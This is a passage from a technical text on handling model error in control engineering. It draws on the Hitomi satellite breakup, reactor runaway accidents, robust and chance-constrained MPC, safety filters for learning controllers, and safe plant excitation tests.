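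Reaction mixtures need to be tested within the normal operating range as well as above it. In November 2024 a reactor making caramel colouring exploded at the Givaudan Sense Colour plant in Louisville, Kentucky, and killed two workers. CSB's tests showed that the mixture could undergo a runaway reaction even at the reactor's normal temperatures and pressures, according to Insurance Journal's *Runaway Reaction Likely Caused Fatal Explosion at Food Color Plant in Ky* (2025). The board's final findings resemble those at T2. The company had not recognised the hazard, and the relief system was not designed for such a reaction, according to Insurance Journal's *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says* (2026).

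However, calorimetry would not reproduce the hot surface layer that Theofanous proposed for Seveso, because a sample of a few grams has nearly the same temperature throughout. To find errors caused by uneven temperatures, an engineer has to examine the real vessel with the stirrer off and the walls at their hottest.

### Hitomi: a rotation that did not exist

The Japanese space agency, JAXA, launched Hitomi, a 2.7-tonne X-ray observatory, in February 2016. The satellite broke up in orbit on 26 March. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) traces the loss to two separate errors: a false estimate of the satellite's rotation and a set of thruster parameters with the wrong signs.

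Hitomi determined its attitude from two instruments. Gyroscopes measured the rotation rate 32 times a second, and a star tracker, a camera that recognises star patterns, measured the attitude itself four times a second. Gyroscopes have a small, slowly changing error called bias, so the software estimated the bias by comparing the two instruments and subtracted it:

$$\hat\omega = \omega_{\text{gyro}} - \hat b$$

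Here $\omega_{\text{gyro}}$ is the measured rate, $\hat b$ the estimated bias and $\hat\omega$ the rate the controller used. If $\hat b$ is wrong by 21.7° per hour, the controller receives a rotation rate of that size when the satellite is not rotating.

After each turn to a new target, the software restarted this estimate. JAXA had set it to react strongly at first, so that observations could begin quickly. As a side effect, $\hat b$ briefly jumped to a high value and then fell as star-tracker measurements came in. This had happened before without harm. On 26 March the star tracker lost track of the stars soon after the restart, probably because too few bright ones were in view, and $\hat b$ stayed at 21.7° per hour.

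| Japan time, 26 March | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 04:10 | The estimate restarts, the star tracker drops out and the false rotation begins |
| About 04:14 | The star tracker is working again, but the software rejects its measurements |
| 05:49 and 07:31 | Telemetry shows the wrong attitude |
| 09:52 to 10:04 | Last telemetry: the wheels hold 112 N·m·s of angular momentum, against a limit of 120 |
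| Between 10:06 and 10:10 | The satellite switches to a safe mode that uses thrusters |
| About 10:37 | Hitomi breaks up |

The software rejected the star tracker's measurements because it was designed to discard any that differed from the calculated attitude by more than 1°. The designers wanted to filter out occasional noise, and the gyroscopes were normally accurate enough to carry on alone. But an error growing at 21.7° per hour reaches 1° in 2 minutes 46 seconds, and the star tracker was out for about four minutes. By the time it returned, the calculated attitude was wrong by about 1.4°, so the software discarded every correct measurement from then on.

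JAXA has since ruled that satellites should not keep rejecting a star tracker's measurements for long periods. A time limit would hardly interfere with the original purpose of filtering out occasional noise. At four measurements a second, five minutes of unbroken rejection is 1,200 measurements in a row, far too many to be occasional noise.

Meanwhile the controller tried to cancel a rotation that did not exist, which made the satellite rotate. A full turn at this rate takes over 16 hours, but by the last contact an axis that should have stayed within 30° of the Sun was about 123° away from it, and the solar arrays were producing too little power.

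Hitomi's on-board fault detection checked the angle to the Sun, but it relied on the software's estimate of the satellite's attitude, which was wrong. Hitomi also carried a Sun sensor that could have measured this angle independently. The designers had left the sensor out of the check because it was accurate only within 20°, while normal observations allowed angles up to 30°, and they wanted to avoid needless interruptions. They had also considered an automatic alarm for a star tracker that stopped contributing, but decided that ground staff could watch for this instead. The instructions to do so never properly reached the operators. Telemetry from three passes over ground stations showed the fault, but JAXA was using those passes only to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody was monitoring the telemetry.

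The false attitude also stopped the magnetic coils from removing angular momentum from the wheels as they normally would. The force on a coil depends on the direction of the Earth's field relative to the satellite, and the software now calculated that direction incorrectly. The momentum in the wheels therefore rose to the limit of 120 N·m·s, and the satellite switched from the wheels to its thrusters.

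### A thruster matrix with the wrong signs

Up to this point Hitomi was probably still recoverable. It was turning at 0.006° per second, and the safe mode only had to find the Sun and point the arrays at it. To do so, the software multiplied each torque request by a drive matrix, a table of numbers that gives the firing time of each thruster. JAXA explained the error with a simplified version. Written out as one equation per thruster, the matrix on board was

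$$\begin{aligned}t_1&=r_{+X}+r_{+Y}+r_{+Z}\\t_2&=r_{+X}-r_{-Y}-r_{-Z}\\t_3&=r_{+Z}-r_{-X}-r_{-Y}\\t_4&=r_{+Y}-r_{-X}-r_{-Z}\end{aligned}$$

The $t$ values are the firing times of the four thrusters. Each $r$ is the size of the torque requested in one direction about one axis and is never negative. The six minus signs in front of the $r$ values should all have been plus signs.

Suppose the satellite is rotating in the positive direction about its Z axis, and the controller requests 100 units of negative Z torque to stop it. With $r_{-Z}=100$ and every other request at zero, the four equations give firing times of

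$$(0,\,-100,\,0,\,-100)$$

A thruster cannot fire for a negative time. But before firing, the software carried out a step to save propellant. Firing all four thrusters equally produces no net torque, so it subtracted the smallest of the four times from each of them. The smallest here is −100, and subtracting it gives

$$(100,\,0,\,100,\,0)$$

These are exactly the firing times for a positive Z torque of 100 units. The thrusters speed up the rotation instead of stopping it. This is the wrong-sign case from the previous section, and the same thing happens about the X and Y axes.

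The propellant-saving step also hid the error, because its subtraction made all four times look normal. Before the subtraction, some of the times were negative, which is impossible, and a simple test could have caught them. Checks for impossible values should therefore come before any step that shifts or limits the numbers.

JAXA's simulation with the real parameters showed the rotation accelerating until the satellite broke. According to its structural analysis, the boom that held an X-ray instrument away from the body would break at 90° per second about the X or Y axis and 125° per second about Z, and the solar arrays would break at their bases at about 150° per second. The lowest of these rates is 15,000 times the rotation that had set off the safe mode. This account of the last half hour is a reconstruction because no telemetry exists from it, but telescopes later tracked 11 pieces, and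 the spin that observers measured roughly fits the calculated limits. Ground controllers could not have intervened because the next scheduled contact after 10:04 was at 16:40.

The wrong signs had been on board for 27 days. Extending the boom had changed the satellite's mass properties, and on 25 February JAXA and the company supporting its operations decided to update the thruster parameters as well, a task not in their pre-launch plan. The program that produced the matrix used negative numbers for torques in the negative direction, but the program that wrote the file for the satellite required positive numbers in the same places. A person therefore had to convert the numbers by hand.

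The operator at the support company had used both programs before but had never done this task and did not know about the conversion. The programs were developers' tools without a manual. The operator verbally asked a colleague to run the simulation but did not explain that it was needed to verify the new parameters, and nobody verified them. JAXA did not check whether they had been verified before having the file sent on 28 February. The wheels steered the satellite in normal operation, so it did not use the new matrix until the emergency.

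### Checks before a model goes into use

Calorimetry tests whether a model contains the right reactions. Hitomi's thruster matrix had a different kind of error, in which somebody transferred the result of a correct calculation incorrectly. Four checks would help an engineer find such errors or limit the damage, either in a thruster matrix or in the prediction model of an MPC controller.

1. **Independent recalculation.** A second person should derive the numbers again from the original data with a different tool, because repeating the same procedure may repeat the same omission. It is often easiest to work backwards. In JAXA's simplified matrix, the net torque about Z is $(t_1-t_2+t_3-t_4)/2$. Putting in the firing times for the negative request gives +100 instead of −100. For a reactor, the engineer can compare the heat that the coolant carried away in past batches with the heat that the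 model predicts for the amount of material that reacted.

2. **A sign test on every axis, in both directions.** Hitomi's positive torques were correct, so a test of one positive command per axis would have passed. All six directions need a test. With the real parameters, a torque impulse of 1 N·m·s about Z required two thrusters to fire for 0.13 seconds. The wheels could have absorbed the result even with the wrong sign, since it is less than 1% of their limit. For a reactor, the engineer raises and lowers each command in the model and checks which way the predicted temperature moves. The prediction should run long enough to show a late reversal, such as the one that a build-up of unreacted material can cause under stronger cooling.

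3. **Simulation of the exact file to be sent.** The test has to use the finished file, since a simulation of the intended values would have missed the omitted conversion. It must also run the mode that uses the new numbers. A month of simulated observations under wheel control would have shown nothing wrong with Hitomi's thruster matrix, while a few minutes of safe mode from a slow positive rotation would have. JAXA now requires a test with a simulator, or something comparable, for any parameters that nobody verified before launch. The person who sends the file should have the written result in hand, because a spoken request was not enough on Hitomi.

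4. **A fallback that does not share the suspect parameters.** When Hitomi entered its safe mode, it switched to its spare computer, gyroscopes, Sun sensor and thrusters. All of this hardware may have been in perfect order, but it used the same wrong matrix. Duplicate equipment protects against broken parts and does nothing about an error that both copies contain.

The first three checks take little effort and are good at catching errors in transferring numbers, but they are much weaker at catching missing knowledge. A simulator, for example, can test a controller only against the physics its developers included. If T2 had used only its own laboratory data to recalculate its heat balance, test every sign and simulate each batch, the results would have agreed with each other but left out the reaction above 199°C.

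The fallback is the check that matters most when an engineer doesn't know what is missing, but it is also the hardest to make independent. At T2 the emergency response to a loss of cooling, in an earlier version of the instructions, was to open the water valves fully, which relied on the same water supply as the normal cooling. The relief disc was separate equipment, but its size came from the same belief about the reaction. An engineer can test for this by taking each number in the model in turn, supposing it to be badly wrong, and asking whether the fallback would still work. (Separate shutdown systems, which belong to a later stage of the work, should pass the same test.)

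JAXA's analysis suggests that Hitomi also had a fallback that would have passed this check, a safe mode that used the wheels. If a Sun sensor with a wider view had triggered it as soon as the Sun was more than 30° off, the satellite would have switched to its spare computer and reset the false bias. The coils could then have removed the momentum normally, and the thrusters would not have fired. Instead, the momentum limit triggered the safe mode. By then the wheels held too much momentum to be used, so the software, as designed, switched almost immediately to the thrusters.

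The satellite might also have survived if its safe mode had kept the old thruster parameters until the new ones had passed a test. The old parameters would have been somewhat inaccurate once the boom was out, but they had the right signs, and feedback can usually correct a moderate error in the strength of a command.

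## Building a margin for model error into the controller

A model that has passed every check still differs from the plant, so the controller needs a margin for the remaining error. The methods differ in what the engineer must know about that error. Offset-free MPC needs the error to settle to a steady value, robust MPC needs an upper bound on it, and chance-constrained MPC needs its probability distribution. A predictive safety filter puts this margin in a separate module, which can guard any controller, even one that explores at random.

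### Estimating the error as a disturbance

Offset-free MPC adds an unknown disturbance $d$ to the model, which stands for everything the model gets wrong. Son, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control*, give the standard linear form:

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k+B_d\,d_k,\qquad d_{k+1}=d_k,\qquad y_k=Cx_k+C_d\,d_k$$

Here $y$ is the measurement, and the matrices describe how the state, the command and the disturbance affect one another. The middle equation models the disturbance as constant. After each measurement, an estimator compares the prediction with the measured value and corrects its estimate $\hat d$ by a fraction of the difference. The controller then plans with $\hat d$ in the model.

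If there are as many disturbances as measurements, the estimate keeps changing for as long as prediction and measurement differ. Once the plant settles, the two must agree, so if the plan predicts that the plant is on target, the prediction is correct. *Offset-free Nonlinear MPC with Koopman-based Surrogate Models* (2025) notes that ordinary MPC with an incorrect model only gets near its target. For instance, the semi-batch reactor with 20% more heat and 20% less cooling settled 5.9 K too hot.

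Suppose the same controller estimates a disturbance every 30 seconds and corrects a fifth of the remaining discrepancy each time. The estimate rises to 287 kW of unmodelled heat, the controller lowers the feed to 1.75 mol/s, and the temperature returns to its target. But the temperature first peaks 1.5 K above the target and spends about eight minutes outside the permitted ±0.7 K. An estimator that corrected the whole discrepancy at once would limit the peak to 0.6 K, but a 0.1 K sensor error would then put its estimate of the heat off by 56 kW.

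The violation occurs because the estimator can detect an error only from its effects. Son and colleagues add that an estimate made in one state is not valid in another, so the method performs poorly during transitions such as a change of target. Their condition for zero steady-state error also assumes that no constraint is active once the plant settles, but the most profitable operating point usually lies on a constraint.

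A constant disturbance describes some errors poorly. The magnetic torque on InnoCube, for example, rises and falls as the satellite circles the Earth. *Robust IMMPC* (2026) extends the method to ramps and sinusoids, provided the engineer knows the linear equations that generate them.

### Planning for the worst error

Robust MPC prevents transient violations by leaving room for an error before it occurs. Let $w$ be the difference between the state the plant reaches after one step and the state the model predicted. The engineer supplies a set $\mathcal{W}$ that contains every possible $w$. The controller plans a path $z_k$ with commands $v_k$, and sends the plant

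$$u_k=v_k+K(x_k-z_k)$$

The second term pulls the plant back towards the planned path, so that the deviation $x_k-z_k$ never leaves a bounded set $\mathcal{E}$. Engineers call this set the tube. With $\mathcal{X}$ for the states that satisfy $g(x)\le 0$, the optimisation problem becomes

$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(z_k,v_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_{k+1}=f(z_k,v_k),\quad z_k\in\mathcal{X}\ominus\mathcal{E},\quad v_k\in\mathcal{U}\ominus K\mathcal{E},\quad z_N\in\mathcal{Z}_f$$

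where $\ell$ is the cost of a step. The set $\mathcal{X}\ominus\mathcal{E}$ contains the states that stay within $\mathcal{X}$ whatever deviation from $\mathcal{E}$ is added to them. The limits on the commands shrink too, because the feedback term needs room to act.

Suppose each prediction of the one-line temperature model from the first section, $x_{k+1}=x_k+u_k$, can be wrong by up to 0.5 K. Without feedback, the deviation from the plan could reach 8.5 K over a 17-step horizon. With $K=-0.5$, feedback halves the existing deviation before each new error is added, so the deviation is at most 0.5 K after one step, 0.75 K after two, and never more than 1 K. The plan must then stay 1 K inside the temperature limits and half a unit inside the command limits.

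*System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) describes the two most common versions. One subtracts the full tube at every step. The other starts with no margin at the measured state and increases the margin with each step it looks ahead.

A controller also needs to know that it will still have a plan at the next step. This is the purpose of the terminal set $\mathcal{Z}_f$, in which the plan must end. From any state in this set, a simple backup rule $\pi_f$ must keep the planned state there without breaking the tightened constraints:

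$$z\in\mathcal{Z}_f\ \Rightarrow\ f(z,\pi_f(z))\in\mathcal{Z}_f,\qquad \mathcal{Z}_f\subseteq\mathcal{X}\ominus\mathcal{E},\qquad \pi_f(z)\in\mathcal{U}\ominus K\mathcal{E}$$

If $v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}$ is an acceptable plan now, then $v_1,\dots,v_{N-1},\pi_f(z_N)$ is an acceptable plan one step later. The plant will then be within the tube around $z_1$, though not exactly at $z_1$. A controller that starts with an acceptable plan therefore always has one, and the plant stays in the recoverable set as long as every error lies in $\mathcal{W}$. *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (2019) proves this for linear models.

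### What the margin costs

If the semi-batch reactor's controller allows for 20% more heat and 20% less cooling than the nominal model predicts, it can feed only 1.75 mol/s instead of 2.63 mol/s. While cooling limits the batch, the lower feed rate cuts output by a third, so the same amount of product takes 50% longer. If the real plant matches the nominal model, a third of its cooling capacity goes unused.

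The cost rises quickly with the size of the error the engineer allows for:

| Error allowed for in both heat and cooling | Permitted feed | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.38 mol/s | 10% |
| 10% | 2.15 mol/s | 18% |
| 20% | 1.75 mol/s | 33% |
| 30% | 1.41 mol/s | 46% |

Tightening a different limit doesn't avoid the loss. If the engineer lowers the planned temperature by 13.3 K and lets the optimiser choose the feed, the coolant is only 26.7 K colder than the planned reactor temperature, and the optimiser again sets the feed to 1.75 mol/s.

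The same percentage margin reduces a satellite's performance much less. Planning the 60° turn with 80% of the available torque increases its duration from 8.5 to 9.5 seconds, because the time is inversely proportional to the square root of the torque. An engineer would rarely object to one extra second, but a plant manager would resist losing a third of production. This puts strong pressure on the plant to choose a small bound for the reactor, where the evidence for a small bound may be weakest.

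### Permitting a stated probability of violation

Chance-constrained MPC avoids paying for the very worst case. It replaces each constraint on the predicted state with

$$\Pr\big(g(x_k)\le 0\big)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the violation probability the engineer will accept. If the prediction error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 K, then $\varepsilon=1\%$ requires a margin of 2.3 K.

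This 1% applies to each step. A two-hour batch with a new plan every 30 seconds has 240 steps. If violations at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one in the batch is 91%. A plant would also satisfy the constraint if one batch in a hundred violated its limit at every step and the rest never did, and the chance would then be 1%.

To keep a whole mission safe with a given probability, the engineer can divide the permitted risk among the steps, as in the earlier exposure calculation. For a 99% chance that the whole batch stays safe, the permitted risk per step falls to 1 in 24,000 and the margin grows from 2.3 to 3.9 K. For a satellite that receives one command a second for five years, the margin is about 6.4 standard deviations if the errors are Gaussian, but no engineer has enough data to know whether they still are that far from the mean.

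Wang and Gros (2021) consider this approach very conservative for long missions. In *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, they propose directly constraining the probability of staying safe over the whole mission. That probability is an average over missions, so a satellite that has had bad luck may reach a state from which its chance of finishing safely is well below 99%, even though the original calculation was correct.

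Replanning complicates the calculation further because each new plan comes with a new allowance of risk. According to *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026), this makes it hard to assess how often the controlled system will actually violate its constraints.

Unlike noise, a fixed model error repeats at every step. The probability of breaking a limit then describes the engineer's uncertainty about the plant rather than how often a given plant will break its limits.

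### The predictive safety filter

The methods so far build the margin into the controller that also pursues production or pointing. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, separate the two tasks. Any controller may propose a command $u_L$, and the filter solves

$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}}\ \lVert u_L-v_0\rVert$$

subject to tightened constraints like those of robust MPC, including the requirement that the plan end in a terminal safe set. At each step it works as follows:

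1. The filter looks for a plan that begins with the proposed command, satisfies every constraint and reaches the safe set within $N$ steps. If there is one, the command goes to the plant unchanged.
2. If there is none, the filter sends the nearest command from which such a plan exists, and stores the rest of that plan as a backup.
3. If it finds no acceptable command at all, it returns to the last successful plan and solves the problem again with one step fewer. The remainder of the old plan shows that a solution exists, as long as the model error is within its bound.
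4. If this continues until the system reaches the safe set, a backup controller takes over and keeps it there.

For a satellite, the safe set might contain slow rotations with the solar arrays facing the Sun. For the semi-batch reactor, it might contain states in which the feed is closed and too little unreacted material remains to cause a runaway reaction.

For example, the satellite with the Sun-sensitive camera is rotating towards the Sun at 10° per second, with 35° left before sunlight enters the camera. A learning controller commands one second of full torque towards the Sun. The satellite would turn 11.7° in that second and then need 26.8° to stop, a total of 38.5°, so the filter rejects the command. The nearest acceptable command is 76% of full torque. If the filter also allows for braking 20% weaker than the model predicts, the limit falls to 40% of full torque.

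With a filter, random commands can leave the recoverable set only if the filter's model or its error bound is wrong. The filter therefore replaces the risk of exploration with the risk of an incorrect model.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180° without passing 185°. The filter started with data only from around the hanging position. After eight trials, or about 30 seconds of motion, the pendulum reached the top without breaking any constraints, while the same learner broke constraints when it ran without the filter. With the published settings, the margin grows to 38% of the limit by the twentieth and last step of the plan.

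### A filter with a learned model

The filter needs a model, which may not exist for a complicated plant. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) introduces X-MPSC, a method that learns the model from data. It trains five neural networks to predict the system's motion and its uncertainty, and computes a tube from each. A command passes only if all five tubes satisfy the constraints and end in the safe set.

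The tests simulated a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, a two-jointed arm and a drone. For each task, a safe but poorly performing controller first collected 8,000 samples, which would take less than three minutes at 50 measurements a second. X-MPSC then broke fewer constraints than five other safe-learning algorithms in most of the tasks, though another method matched it on the drone.

Adding a rough physical model, with parameters 20% off, cut violations by about another factor of ten, leaving none in the pendulum task and almost none with the drone. So even a model with errors as large as those in the reactor example can improve a filter that combines it with data.

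In most tasks, the optimiser failed to find a plan in at most 2% of steps, but in the worst run with the arm it failed in about 39%. Whenever this happened, X-MPSC followed its last successful plan. If the failures continued for a whole horizon, it replaced the hard constraints with penalties, and the guarantee no longer applied.

Five networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) call the uncertainty handling in X-MPSC heuristic and argue that it lets the optimiser exploit errors in regions with little data. They report that such filters frequently fail. Their filter, UPSi, rejects any plan that enters a region where the networks disagree too much compared with the random noise they predict. It was substantially safer than earlier neural-network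 filters in standard simulated tests. However, the proof for UPSi assumes that the networks' systematic error is negligible wherever they agree, and the tests used a simplified version of the method.

*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) adapts these filters to policies that propose several courses of action, and bounds how much the filtering can reduce performance.

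### A satellite with a forbidden direction

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (Yang and Ben-Larbi, 2026) tests a different kind of filter on almost the same problem as the camera example. A simulated satellite had to turn to a new attitude without pointing its telescope into a cone around a bright object. Yang and Ben-Larbi trained the learning controller with a penalty for approaching the cone. They then ran it 10,000 times, with and without the filter, from starting attitudes 80° to 180° away from the target.

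The filter uses a control barrier function, a formula that gives a warning before the constraint itself is broken:

$$h=\kappa+\frac{\dot\kappa\,|\dot\kappa|}{2\mu}$$

Here $\kappa$ is negative outside the cone and positive inside, and $\dot\kappa$ is its rate of change. The second term works like a stopping distance, with $\mu$ as the braking the filter relies on. At each step the filter picks the torque nearest to the proposed one that keeps $h$ below zero with a small margin. It doesn't compute a whole plan, so it needs much less calculation than a predictive filter, but somebody has to find a suitable formula for $h$ first.

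| | No filter | Filter, $\mu=0.0025$ | Filter, $\mu=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that entered the cone | 2.66% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that did not settle on the target | 0.32% | 0.22% | 0.70% |
| Average time to settle | 27.8 s | 28.5 s | 37.2 s |

The penalty alone left 266 violations in 10,000 runs, far too many if each one destroys a telescope. The filter eliminated them all and made manoeuvres 2% longer. With the smaller $\mu$, which assumes much weaker braking, manoeuvres took a third longer than without a filter and more of them failed to settle. An excessive margin can therefore prevent a satellite from doing its job.

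The study does not show how well the filter performs with an incorrect model. The satellite had the same moments of inertia as in training, the simulation included no disturbances, and Yang and Ben-Larbi set the filter's allowance for disturbances close to zero. A test with weaker torque or a different inertia would give better evidence of the risk in orbit.

### If the error bound is wrong

All these guarantees depend on an assumption about the error. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) says that a tube protects the system only if the disturbance bounds and the model are valid. One objection is that this only moves the danger from the model to the bound. Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, state this objection mathematically. No finite amount of data can guarantee that a bounded set contains every future error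 unless the engineer makes some assumption about the system.

A margin can still help when the model error exceeds the bound it was designed for. Suppose the reactor runs at 1.75 mol/s, which allows for errors of 20% each, but the real errors are 25% each. With a constant feed, the reactor leaves its temperature band after about three minutes and levels off 4.4 K too high, compared with 26.7 K without a margin. Similarly, if a satellite's braking is 25% weaker than modelled, a controller designed for 20% weaker braking overshoots the 60° turn by 2°, compared with 10° without a margin. But those 2° use up the entire gap between the camera's view and the Sun. The reactor figures also hold only if no second reaction starts within the extra 4.4 K.

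*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) acknowledges that even minor deviations from the assumptions can leave a predictive filter with no acceptable plan when the system most needs one. The paper adds a recovery step that always has a solution. This step calculates the smallest constraint violation possible from the present state, then allows the filter only that much. Under the model, the system returns to the states where the original filter works. This helps a reactor that is 1 K too hot, but it cannot restore a burnt-out camera, and it still uses the model whose error caused the problem.

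Engineers can also derive the bound from recorded errors. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (Vogel, Carron and colleagues, 2025) does this without assuming a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. The method takes complete recorded sequences of disturbances, calculates how far each would push the system off its planned path, and makes the tube wide enough to cover nearly all of these deviations. The bound applies to the whole mission, which avoids the problem of adding up risks over many steps.

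But for a 1% risk, this method needs at least 99 independent recorded sequences, each as long as the mission. For a risk of one in a million, it needs 999,999. Recording that many two-hour batches one after another would take 228 years. The new mission must also come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and fouled cooling surfaces or a new supplier of raw material would break that condition. These requirements make the method much better suited to limiting the risk of spoiled batches than the risk of toxic releases.

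For irreversible outcomes, the bound has to come mainly from physics, which is often easier than building an exact model. An engineer may not know how fast a mixture will react, but calorimetry can show the most heat it can release. Similarly, a ground test can give the minimum torque of a satellite's wheel even if the exact torque is uncertain. The engineer can check such a bound separately from the controller and have the software compare each prediction with the next measurement. A single error larger than the bound, after allowing for sensor noise, proves that the bound is wrong.

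*Physical AI* (2026) warns that small tracking errors do not prove that a model is valid. At T2 Laboratories, an error bound fitted to normal batches would have been far too small for the second reaction.

The lesson of that accident, to stay within tested conditions, also guards against a wrong bound. UPSi enforces this rule automatically by limiting disagreement between networks, and Wabersich and Zeilinger's original filter does so with a similar constraint. A fixed limit on temperature or rotation rate is cruder but does not depend on a network's estimate of its own uncertainty. With either kind of limit, the controller collects no data outside the tested region, so the engineer has no grounds for enlarging the region later.

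## Collecting data to correct the model without random commands

Correcting a wrong model requires informative data, but a controller that runs a plant smoothly produces little of it. Kono and Koizumi (2023) note in *Model Life Extension for Continuous Process* that the targets in a continuous plant, which reflect production rates and product quality, often stay constant for several months, so the commands and measurements vary too little to fit an accurate new model. Meanwhile the plant ages, and the old model becomes less accurate.

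The variation that does occur can also produce a wrong model. Suppose a reactor's temperature deviation is $x=Gu+d$, where $u$ is the change in coolant temperature, $G$ the gain and $d$ an outside disturbance, and the controller responds with $u=-Kx$. If only disturbances move the plant, every recorded pair of $u$ and $x$ satisfies $x=-u/K$. An engineer who fits a line through the data will find a gain of $-1/K$, whatever $G$ is. With $G=1.5$ and $K=0.5$, the fitted gain is −2, which has the wrong sign.

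### Commands that control and investigate

The remedy is excitation, which means deliberately varying the commands to learn how the system responds. If the engineer adds a known change $v$ to the command, so that $u=-Kx+v$, the parts of $x$ and $u$ caused by $v$ are in the ratio $G$, and the engineer can estimate the gain despite the disturbances.

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum generalized this idea into what he called dual control. Each command both moves the system and yields information that improves later commands, so choosing the best command requires considering both effects.

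Suppose a reactor is on target today and has to be 10 K hotter tomorrow. The controller does not know whether one unit of command raises the temperature by 0.5 K or 1.5 K, and the two are equally likely. If it minimises only today's error, it sends no command today and so learns nothing about the effect. Its best command tomorrow is then 8 units, which raises the temperature by 4 K or 12 K and gives an average squared error of 20 K². If it sends one unit today as a test, today's average squared error is 1.25 K², but the controller can use the measured rise to determine which value is correct and make tomorrow's command almost exact.

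An exact dual controller would have to plan for every measurement that might arrive and for how each would change its later plans, which is impractical for all but very small problems. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) describes active learning in MPC as largely heuristic, without strong guarantees that the controller explores enough. Dual control also doesn't make a test safe. An informative command may break a constraint, so the controller needs a separate method to enforce its constraints.

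### A plant test in six steps

Plant engineers had practical ways of exciting a process long before learning controllers existed. A careful test goes as follows:

1. **Detect the error.** The residual is the measured value minus the value the model predicted for it. If the model is right, residuals average about zero and are unrelated to recent commands. With sensor noise of 0.3 K, the average of 100 independent residuals has a standard deviation of 0.03 K, so a steady error of 0.1 K shows up in the average but not in any single reading. An offset-free controller absorbs steady errors into its disturbance estimate, so the engineer should watch that estimate too.
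2. **Choose the input to test.** Residuals that rise and fall with one command suggest that the model has that command's effect wrong. Kono and Koizumi list correlation analysis, Bayesian inference and statistical tests as ways to find the faulty pairs of input and output. Finding them first saves a lot of time, because large continuous processes can take dozens of hours to settle. At 24 hours per step, testing 30 inputs one after another would take a month.
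3. **Bound the size and rate of the change.** The size must be large enough to measure and small enough to keep the plant within its limits under the worst plausible gain. The rate must leave time to reverse it.
4. **Run the test with operators present.** The signal is a single step or a sequence that switches between two levels.
5. **Stop on conditions written down beforehand.** These might be a temperature within 1 K of its limit, a residual larger than the assumed error bound, or a failed sensor. The operators also need to know which command to return to.
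6. **Refit the model and validate it on fresh data.** A model with enough parameters can match the data that produced it and still predict badly.

The second step matters even when the engineer knows the size of the error. In the semi-batch example, the disturbance estimate settled at 287 kW of unmodelled heat. This fits a reaction that releases 50% more heat than modelled, cooling that is a third weaker than modelled, or the true combination of 20% more heat and 20% less cooling. If the engineer cuts the feed by a tenth and leaves the cooling at its maximum, the unmodelled heat falls by 29 kW in the first case, stays the same in the second and falls by 11 kW in the third.

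### Choosing the size of a step

Take the vessel from the heat-balance table with its coolant at 332 K, which settles at about 336 K. The engineer wants to measure how far the reactor warms for each kelvin of coolant. The model predicts about 1.5 K, but the engineer cannot rule out 2.5 K. The temperature must stay below 340 K during the test, and 1 K of the 4 K available is reserved for disturbances. The largest permissible step is then

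$$s_{\max}=\frac{4-1}{2.5}=1.2\ \text{K}$$

The smallest useful step depends on the noise. If each reading has a standard deviation of 0.3 K and the engineer averages 24 readings before the step and 24 after the reactor has settled (ten minutes each, at one reading every 25 seconds), the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt{2/24}=0.087$ K. To know the gain to within 0.2 with about 95% confidence, the engineer needs

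$$s_{\min}=\frac{2\times0.087}{0.2}=0.87\ \text{K}$$

A step of 1 K satisfies both conditions. If the limit were 338.5 K instead of 340 K, the largest step would be 0.6 K, and the engineer would have to average 50 readings on each side, or about 21 minutes. If the largest permissible step is too small to measure in a reasonable time, the engineer should not run the test at that operating point.

Stepping the coolant temperature down first gives nearly the same information as stepping it up, and it moves this reactor away from runaway. In a semi-batch reactor, lowering the temperature may instead increase the risk of runaway, because cooling can let unreacted material build up.

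The engineer cannot separate the command's effect from a drift with a single step. If the feed warms the reactor by 0.5 K during the test, the engineer will overestimate the gain by 0.5. Switching the coolant between 331.5 and 332.5 K several times, at irregular intervals, largely removes this problem, since a slow drift won't follow the switches. The engineer fixes every value and switching time in advance, even though the sequence may look random, and can simulate the whole test before running it. Unlike Gaussian noise, the sequence also has no rare large deviations.

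The result is valid only near the conditions of the test. Raising the coolant from 332 to 333 K would raise the reactor temperature by about 1.6 K. With coolant at 338 K, the reactor has no steady temperature and runs away, but a straight-line extrapolation from the test would predict a reactor temperature of about 346 K.

On a satellite, the same kind of test can take two seconds. One second of permitted torque on InnoCube's long axis changes the rotation rate by 3.3° per second, and one second of opposite torque should stop the rotation after a total turn of 3.3°. If braking is 20% weaker than the model assumes, the satellite will still be rotating at about 0.7° per second, which a gyroscope accurate to 0.05° per second can easily detect. If the operators in the earlier example had run this test first, they would have found the weak braking before the 60° turn that destroyed the camera.

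### Using changes that happen anyway

Kono and Koizumi propose a way to postpone such tests. Operators change at least one target every few months for production reasons, while the plant typically ages over years. The records around each change therefore contain some excitation, and the plant is nearly the same from one change to the next. From these records they estimate a correction $\Delta R$ to the old model's coefficients $R$ by minimising

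$$\frac{1}{2N}\,\lVert Y-(R+\Delta R)X\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert\Delta R\rVert_1$$

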